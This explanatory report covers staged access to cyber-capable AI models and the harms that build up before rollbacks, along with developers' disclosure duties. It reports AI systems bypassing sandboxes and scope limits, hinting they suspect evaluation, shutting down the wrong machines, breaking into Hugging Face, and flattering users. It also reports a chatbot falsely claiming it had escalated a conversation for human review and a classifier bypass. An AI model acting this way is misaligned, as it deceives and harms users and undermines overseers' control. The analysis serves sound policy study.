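Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on April 7 and said the company did not plan to make it generally available. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and said more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

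Anthropic staged access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic reported that flaw privately and described it only after a fix was out. For many flaws that were still unfixed, it published cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now.

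On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was software where a successful attack could be catastrophic. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

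### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests.

Only a week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for such a release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggests how it was ready so quickly. The company doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch, so it seems to have made the safeguards strong by giving up much of their precision.

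Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

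The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had reported a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

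Outside experts also disputed the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

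The public evidence supports the critics' view of how dangerous this bypass was. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone with access to the weaker models could check its claim, whereas the government's letter gave no specific details. The government had a better case for a short pause, since three days after launch nobody could be sure that a narrow bypass wouldn't lead to a broad one. But nationality was a poor criterion, because the order as written would have let an American criminal keep Fable 5 while taking it from a foreign engineer who worked on its safeguards.

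Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set in law.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, but overseas Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, this made the public version less useful, and other models freely did what the classifier blocked.

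### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at the government's request. OpenAI judged that the flagship version, Sol, did not cross the risk threshold in its rules and was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks. OpenAI would presumably have released the model widely that day if the government hadn't asked it to wait.

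Accounts differ on the government's role. NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report that the government had approved the partners' names. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation, in which case the company would still have chosen its own customers. OpenAI didn't name the customers at launch, so outsiders couldn't judge the selection.

OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders the process is meant to help. It called the preview a short-term step towards wide release within weeks, and the public got the model on July 9. The preview lasted 13 days, too short for anyone to patch much software, but it gave the government time to look at the model and OpenAI time to keep testing.

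### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had been restricting specialised models since spring. In late April it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for a select group of approved users, a move that Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) describes as a response to Mythos Preview. In August OpenAI added a second tier to Daybreak, its access programme for security work. Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026) reports that only the higher tier got the stronger model.

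OpenAI believed that GPT-6 Astra, its general flagship model, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them without human help. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra to add stricter controls. On September 3 it released the model to businesses in Daybreak and said a version with added cyber guardrails would follow for paying ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that both versions blocked the most advanced cyber functions. Axios had reported two days earlier that OpenAI would reserve those functions for a small group of testers, so even vetted businesses did not get the full model.

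GPT-6.1 Astra never reached a stage with outside users. OpenAI shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to a late-September *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. Vetting customers would have done little about this fault. Checks on identity and purpose keep out people who want to attack others, but a trustworthy security team can still do damage if its agent attacks a system the team never named.

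OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model in November that was meant to solve both problems. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set and offers it only through Daybreak.

### From invitations to applications

Anthropic's restricted access has widened since the spring, but Mythos itself has not become public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, merged Project Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals. The company's general models block most cybersecurity work, and the programme loosens those blocks for people who qualify. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, describes the three tiers:

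- Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access, for people who simulate attacks, is open only to organisations.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and the strictest checks, and took in the Glasswing members.

Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, and by December 15 those in Defense Access must stop using API keys and sign in with a method that resists phishing. A stolen key would let an attacker gain access as a vetted user.

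Such precautions matter more as the list grows. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of a thief or dishonest employee misusing its access, the chance of at least one case in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. At 100,000, the same risk would mean about 100 cases a year. A developer can't rely on choosing good users at that scale and has to depend on monitoring and on limits within each tier.

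Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, again as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Business customers outside the verification programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. They get the model's findings but can't give it any task they like. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 suggestion that developers share a dangerous model's outputs instead of the model.

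On November 30 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud. Nearly eight months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic still limits the model to vetted organisations, now including life scientists, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What the limited phases found

The best-documented findings are flaws in other people's software. By June 2, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. A subset of the participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). One participant, the contractor Booz Allen, said one analyst had reviewed eight systems in 12 days, work that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

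These numbers are large, but the participants reported them themselves. As unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out, Anthropic has not said how many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities were severe or how many have been fixed. Without knowing how many have been fixed, outsiders can't tell how much safer the head start has made the software.

Much less is public about what restricted users found wrong with the models. OpenAI said it would "continue testing" with the 20 GPT-5.6 customers, but no developer seems to have described a fault they discovered. A trusted partner did find the bypass in Fable 5, but that was the public model. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such tests are harder to rely on because, according to Anthropic, outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often included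 suspicions of being evaluated than those from any other recent Claude model.

Anthropic's other promises from 2026 include early government access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and a shared scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on the first criterion, so an agreed scale might have prevented the June order.

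### Time to patch against unequal access

The main argument for restricting access is that defenders need time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for restricting Mythos Preview, although he is often critical of AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That estimate may have been too long, since OpenAI said Astra had reached its Critical threshold less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

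A head start helps defenders only as far as they use it to fix flaws, and Anthropic says that verifying and patching them is now the bottleneck. If partners know of 10,000 serious flaws and fix 1,000 a month, a six-month lead leaves 4,000 open when attackers catch up. Giving more organisations the model would uncover more flaws without fixing them, so funding repairs may do more good than adding partners. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, compared with its $100 million in credits for finding flaws.

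Restricted access also favours the organisations that get it first. The first Glasswing partners were mostly among the largest technology companies, which could protect their products while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic's later expansion to water and healthcare, and OpenAI's subsidised access for utilities and local governments, reduce this unfairness. Anthropic's criterion, that a successful attack on the software could be catastrophic, is defensible, but it may leave out a town's only hospital. Most of the organisations with access are also unnamed, so outsiders can't check whether a developer applied its own criterion or favoured its customers.

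When the government picks the customers, it can also reward companies it likes. There is no evidence that it did so with GPT-5.6, but the public had no customer list or selection criteria to check. Officials have a reason to be involved, because a developer has a commercial interest in judging its own model safe, and they may know about threats that the company doesn't. Anthropic had asked to be taken seriously about the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said its chief executive had told Washington he had "created a cyber weapon". Both developers accepted some government testing before release. They have a stronger objection to case-by-case approval, since a company can't plan a release around unwritten criteria.

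The last drawback is that a small, well-behaved group finds few faults. If a problem affects one in 20 organisations' set-ups, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 customers will run into it. Vetting also makes the group less likely to find successful attacks, because it excludes the people most likely to try them. Government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the report that led to its withdrawal still surfaced within three days. Wide use also showed how often the safeguards got in the way, as many users complained. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that no evaluation can represent every product set-up or real-world workflow.

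Developers can get part of both benefits by releasing a model widely with its dangerous functions blocked and giving vetted users full access, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. The public then finds ordinary faults while defenders keep their lead. But public access depends on the classifiers that block the dangerous functions, and the June order showed that one narrow bypass can end it for everyone.

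## What harm reaches people before a rollback, and can it be undone?

At a large service, a fault can reach thousands or millions of conversations before the developer reverses it. A rollback prevents new cases but can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. A rollback can also harm people who have grown attached to the version it removes.

### Counting the exposure

The number of faulty conversations that an update adds is roughly:

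*E* = *N* × *s* × *r* × *t*

The number of extra faulty conversations before a rollback can be estimated by multiplying the number of conversations per day, the share that get the update, the added fault rate and the days until reversal. At 100 million conversations a day and one extra fault per 100,000, a full release reversed after four days would produce 4,000 extra faulty conversations. Releasing the update to 1% of traffic for the same period would produce 40.

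The time *t* has three parts: noticing the fault, deciding what to do and reversing the update. A small canary reduces harm mainly during the last two. In the earlier example of a sequential test, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 faults per 100,000 took about 1.8 million conversations per group. By then the new version has caused about 18 extra faults, whatever the size of the canary. If the developer then needs two days to decide and reverse the update, a canary at 1% of traffic causes another 20 extra faults in that time, while a test at 50% causes another 1,000.

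The formula counts faulty conversations, but the harm from each one varies widely. Someone who gets bad advice about a medicine may check it with a pharmacist or follow it.

### How long two reversals took

OpenAI finished rolling back HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, about five days after first releasing it. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI took 16 hours to stop its chatbot, Grok, from posting antisemitic replies on the social network X.

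| Step | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Update goes live | April 24; complete on April 25 | July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time |
| Warning signs | Some testers uneasy before launch; users complain straight after it | xAI sees bad replies on the morning of July 8 |
| Decision | By Sunday, April 27 | July 8 |
| First relief | New system prompt, late on April 27 | xAI turns off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8 |
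| Full reversal | Starts on April 28 and takes about 24 hours | xAI deletes the faulty instructions; the account returns on July 12 |

If OpenAI's rollout and rollback each progressed evenly over a day, users' exposure to HH equaled about four days of full release, and the new system prompt reduced the effect on the last of those days. Noticing the problem took longest, because OpenAI watched early use for two days before it was sure, even though users complained right away. Deciding on Friday evening instead of Sunday would have cut the exposure by about half.

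The small A/B test before launch did not shorten any of this because it measured approval, and HH did well on that. If nobody recognises a fault while the share *s* is limited, the limit only delays it.

Rolling back HH also ended less of the harm than the dates suggest, because OpenAI restored GG, which was itself too sycophantic. GG then stayed the default for about 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it in August. If GG's added fault rate was a tenth of HH's, it did about two and a half times as much harm in those 100 days as HH did in four. The real ratio is unknown.

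### What went wrong with Grok

Grok publicly answers people's posts from an account on X. On July 7, xAI changed code that supplied Grok's instructions and accidentally restored old ones. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the results. Under these instructions, Grok was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and it was to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. Grok therefore repeated and strengthened extremist views that users had expressed earlier in a thread.

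Grok praised Adolf Hitler and accused people with Jewish surnames of extreme activism against white people. xAI began deleting the posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*). A Turkish court blocked access to Grok over alleged insults to President Erdoğan and others, and Poland said it would report Grok to the European Union (afaqs!, *Elon Musk's Grok AI apologises for its horrific behaviour*).

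The exposure formula understates this kind of harm because anyone on X could read the replies. One hateful public post may reach thousands of people, including those it insults, whereas a hateful answer in a private chat reaches only one. Trying the new code on 5% of replies first would have cut the number of bad posts to about a twentieth over the same 16 hours, but screenshots of the remaining posts might still have spread widely.

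xAI reversed its update faster than OpenAI for two main reasons. The fault was impossible to miss, whereas flattery can pass for friendliness. xAI could also turn off one public account while people went on using Grok in private, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, explained. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users on ChatGPT and could hardly switch it off for a day. Claude's faults of 2025 and 2026 were harder to see than either of these, and they lasted from four days to about six weeks.

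### Ways to reverse a change

Turning off a feature is the fastest remedy because the developer doesn't have to find the cause first. Users lose the feature in the meantime. Grok's account, for example, was silent for more than three days.

The switch also has to cover every way of reaching the feature. In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, after users had spent weeks using Grok to undress women and children in pictures. The separate Grok app still let people generate images without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

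Changing the system prompt is nearly as fast, since no server has to load new weights, but an emergency prompt usually goes out with little testing. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that one sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. A new prompt also doesn't change the weights, so it can soften a habit the model learned in training but not remove it. Grok's fault was in the prompt itself, so deleting the lines responsible removed the cause.

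During a canary, most servers still run the old version, so the developer can roll back in minutes by routing requests to them. After a full release, those servers may already have the new version, and the developer then has to reload the old one across the whole service while people are using it. That probably explains much of the 24 hours that OpenAI's rollback took. Keeping some spare servers on the old version for a week after a release would make a fast rollback possible, but those servers would sit idle.

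A full model rollback restores the old weights and removes everything in the update, including the improvements, so OpenAI went back no further than GG. Customers who had adapted their prompts to the new version would also have to change them back.

Sometimes no earlier version is good enough, and the developer has to train a new one. Training a model to fix one behavior can disturb others, as the rise in GPT-6 Luna's factual errors suggests. A repaired model therefore needs the same staged release as any other update.

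### What is documented, alleged and unknown

OpenAI has described what HH did wrong, but it has not published how often this happened, how many conversations HH handled or how many people were harmed. Assuming, as before, 100 million conversations a day, there would have been 4,000 harmful conversations over four days if the update made one in 100,000 harmful, and 4 million if it made one in 100 harmful. Nothing public narrows this range much. OpenAI's later estimates of how many users are in distress don't help, because they date from after GPT-5 had become the default.

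There is better evidence that some people came to harm while using ChatGPT in 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their article ties the crises to months of flattering behaviour, not to HH alone. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused every crisis, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. Mental health professionals told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, are most at risk.

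Beginning in May 2025, after the rollback, ChatGPT spent nearly a month convincing Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of the transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks wanted to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. He then wrote to the support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and a general message about hallucination. So a developer can take a long time to notice a fault even when a victim describes it in detail. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had received puzzling emails from users in a similar state as early as March.

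The most serious claims are mostly still allegations. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who died in April 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The son had started talking to the chatbot about suicide in March, so HH can't have started the problem. In October 2026, two other plaintiffs alleged that several months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT had left them with psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

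*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits that month, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. In San Francisco, families are still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

Even if the plaintiffs win, the cases may reveal little about the effects of any single update, because someone who talked to GPT-4o for half a year used several versions. OpenAI could learn more from its own A/B tests by comparing how many people on each version later showed signs of a crisis. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know who had which version.

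### What a rollback leaves behind

The clearest harm that a rollback can't undo comes from bad advice that people have already followed. After the April 2025 update, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). Nobody seems to have verified the post. If it is true, withdrawing the update a few days later helped that person only if they heard about it and reconsidered.

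In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and discouraged her from telling her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that she died in February, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. That is a reason to expect better answers from newer models, but it doesn't help someone who is still following an older model's advice.

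A developer could reduce this harm by contacting the people affected, as a carmaker does in a recall. OpenAI didn't mention any such effort in its two public statements about HH in 2025. Finding the right people would be difficult, because in the example of four days at full release, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations would raise about 400,000 false alarms alongside the 4,000 real cases. Putting a notice on every conversation about medicines from those four days would be easier. The notice would tell users that OpenAI has withdrawn the version and that they should check its advice with a doctor. Many people would get an unnecessary warning, but that seems acceptable when the advice could be dangerous.

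The effects of an agent's actions may also outlast the version that took them. When GPT-5.6 Sol shut down the wrong virtual machines, restoring an older model would not have brought back the unsaved work. Backups and an accurate log of the agent's actions let a company repair some of this damage, but they cannot undo a payment to a thief or an email that the recipient has read. Similarly, a user can change a leaked password but cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again.

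Models can also harm people who don't use them. The women whose pictures Grok altered, for example, may never have used it. Such harm sometimes happens before any release, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test.

Some effects of a bad version also persist inside the product. ChatGPT's memory can hold notes the bad version made while flattering someone, and old conversations still contain its flattering replies. The restored model reads both and may continue to flatter the user. A developer could start affected users on a clean history, but many would object to losing their notes.

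Dependence builds slowly and can remain after the behaviour that encouraged it has stopped. The best long-term evidence comes from Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned it. Their posts came to focus more on relationships, but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions described attachments that developed in stages, as human relationships do.

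The researchers used statistical methods to separate the app's effect from other causes, but interviewees often turned to an AI companion while grieving or after a breakup, and matching people on their posts can't fully account for that. ChatGPT is also a different product, and most people use it mainly for things other than companionship. The results are still consistent with Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who look to AI companions for emotional support.

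This kind of harm depends on how long each person is exposed, so it can't be estimated by multiplying the number of conversations by a fault rate. A mild version that stays in use for months can do more harm of this kind than HH did in four days, and it is less likely to trigger a rollback because no single reply looks alarming.

### When the remedy hurts

In early August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that people described the loss much as they would a friend's death. The posts came from people who had joined the protest, so they can't show how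 common the feeling was.

A larger study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compares the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT with an earlier change to Replika, which suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. They examined 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

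Boles (2026) reports the results in the *Harvard Gazette* article *Chatbot attachment issues*. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also increased, with users writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of these posts on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

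These figures are evidence of real distress, but they don't measure how many people became ill, because the researchers classified words and did not examine patients. Redditors choose to post, and they tend to be heavy users. People who dislike an update also have more reason to post than people who like it, so a forum can become more negative than users overall. On the ChatGPT forum, complaints about GPT-5's other qualities would count as negative posts too. De Freitas expects ordinary users to react less strongly but still be affected, though his data can't test this.

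The stronger reaction on the Replika forum makes sense because people use that app for companionship, but ChatGPT users can become just as attached. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a 45-year-old mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion. She was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, people like her missed the same warmth that had made it risky for some users. A developer should still withdraw a harmful version, but this is another reason to do so quickly, because the longer people have a version, the more of them will be hurt by losing it. HH was available for only a few days, whereas GPT-4o in its various versions had been part of ChatGPT for 15 months when GPT-5 arrived.

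Bringing a model back is kind to the people who miss it, but it may prolong their distress. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of a paper from the MIT Media Lab, says that distress depends less on the technical change than on how the user interprets it. Users who think the loss is reversible may get stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for about six months, until it shut the model down on February 13, 2026, so some users lost it twice. But the extra months also gave people time to prepare, and the paper doesn't show whether those who used that time were better off.

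Advance notice doesn't prevent the distress, since people felt it even though OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 before releasing it. A period when both versions are available probably helps more, because people can switch at their own pace. OpenAI now generally retires models that are two generations old, which makes retirement dates easier to predict. GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes users who find the prospect painful. Several of them seem to have practical complaints rather than grief. They say that the newer models write worse or can't do their security research, and more time before the retirement won't solve that.

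## What must developers disclose about experimental releases and live tests?

OpenAI tells users when it will retire a model, but developers rarely tell users that the version they are using is a trial. Duties to test a model and publish the results usually begin when a developer deploys it, but companies and lawmakers define deployment differently.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

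On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone could use it in the free Gemini app. Google didn't publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety, wanted feedback from a limited release, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

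Critics replied that a model anyone can use poses the same risks whatever its label. They also pointed out that 16 companies, including Google, had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety protocols (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release and before general availability. Outside experts called it sparse and noted that it didn't mention Google's own safety framework. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

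The company's explanation would have been reasonable for a few hundred testers, but Google released the model in a free app, which is not a limited release. The experimental label warned users to expect faults but did not reduce the number of people exposed to them. Nobody has shown that the delay caused serious harm. Google later reported that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, but for three weeks outsiders had only the company's assurance of this.

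Google's rules at the time left room for the delay. The version that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February tied an important check, the review of a safety case, to general availability and required it only for models that had reached a critical level. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model is first released outside Google. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk, but an experimental model in a free app wouldn't qualify for this exception.

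The framework still doesn't commit Google to publishing a model card. It says only that Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk that Google has not mitigated. In practice, Google has become quicker to publish. It released a model card and a separate report on severe risks when it launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025.

### What each company counts as a deployment

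An A/B test usually involves a new version of a model that people already use. Google DeepMind counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It reassesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, some agents that only staff use, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Releasing a model's weights or adding a significant feature can also require a new assessment. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

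OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish safety findings with each frontier model release. The promise depends on which models OpenAI considers frontier. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so these definitions may soon change.

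Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all "publicly deployed" models. The report must also cover internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already reported, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It has 30 days to do the same after judging that an internal model is significantly riskier.

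The rule on internal models is the most useful part, because it can reveal risks that no customer has encountered. But the policy's section on scope doesn't make clear whether a model like Mythos Preview, which went to about 200 chosen organisations, counts as publicly deployed. Anthropic also decides what "significantly more capable" means. Its 2025 policy used more measurable tests, such as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements.

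The table applies these rules, and California's law, to the trials described in earlier sections. Several entries are interpretations, particularly for leaderboards.

| Trial | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Reviews high-risk uses of models that reach certain levels | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal models that add significant risk | Not a deployment, but the developer must manage the risk |
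| Trusted testers | External, but Google may skip the assessment | Covers frontier models | Unclear | Exempt if the main purpose is evaluation |
| Codenamed leaderboard model | External; possibly low-risk | Covers frontier models | Unclear | Probably exempt as evaluation |
| A/B group | Reassesses only for a material gain | Covers updates that may reach a new threshold | In the next Risk Report, if public | Report needed if "substantially modified" |
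| Public preview | Assessment first | Covers frontier models | Covers it as a public model | Report needed for a new frontier model |

Probably none of these rules would have required a special assessment or report for HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it was more agreeable but not more dangerous by the companies' thresholds.

### What the law requires for an updated model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers who place a general-purpose model on the market to keep its technical documentation current, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU for commercial distribution or use, whether or not anyone pays, so a free preview can count. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions.

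The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so the existing duties still apply after an update. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

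The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office before a developer places a systemic-risk model on the market. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

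OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets these rules, gives examples of what could require an update: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new product integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

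Under the Code, a model is similarly safe if it adds no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher than a suitable reference model on simple tests of dangerous capability, and has no known difference that could be expected to raise the risk. The developer can then skip the outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires. This sensibly avoids repeating expensive tests for every small update, but a model that flatters people more could easily qualify.

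The Code also lists staged access among its possible safety measures. A developer can start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or delay publishing the weights. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as when more users get access. After release, it must monitor the model, for example through user feedback, incident forms and public leaderboards. The Code supports canary releases and trusted-tester phases but doesn't require any particular stage or size.

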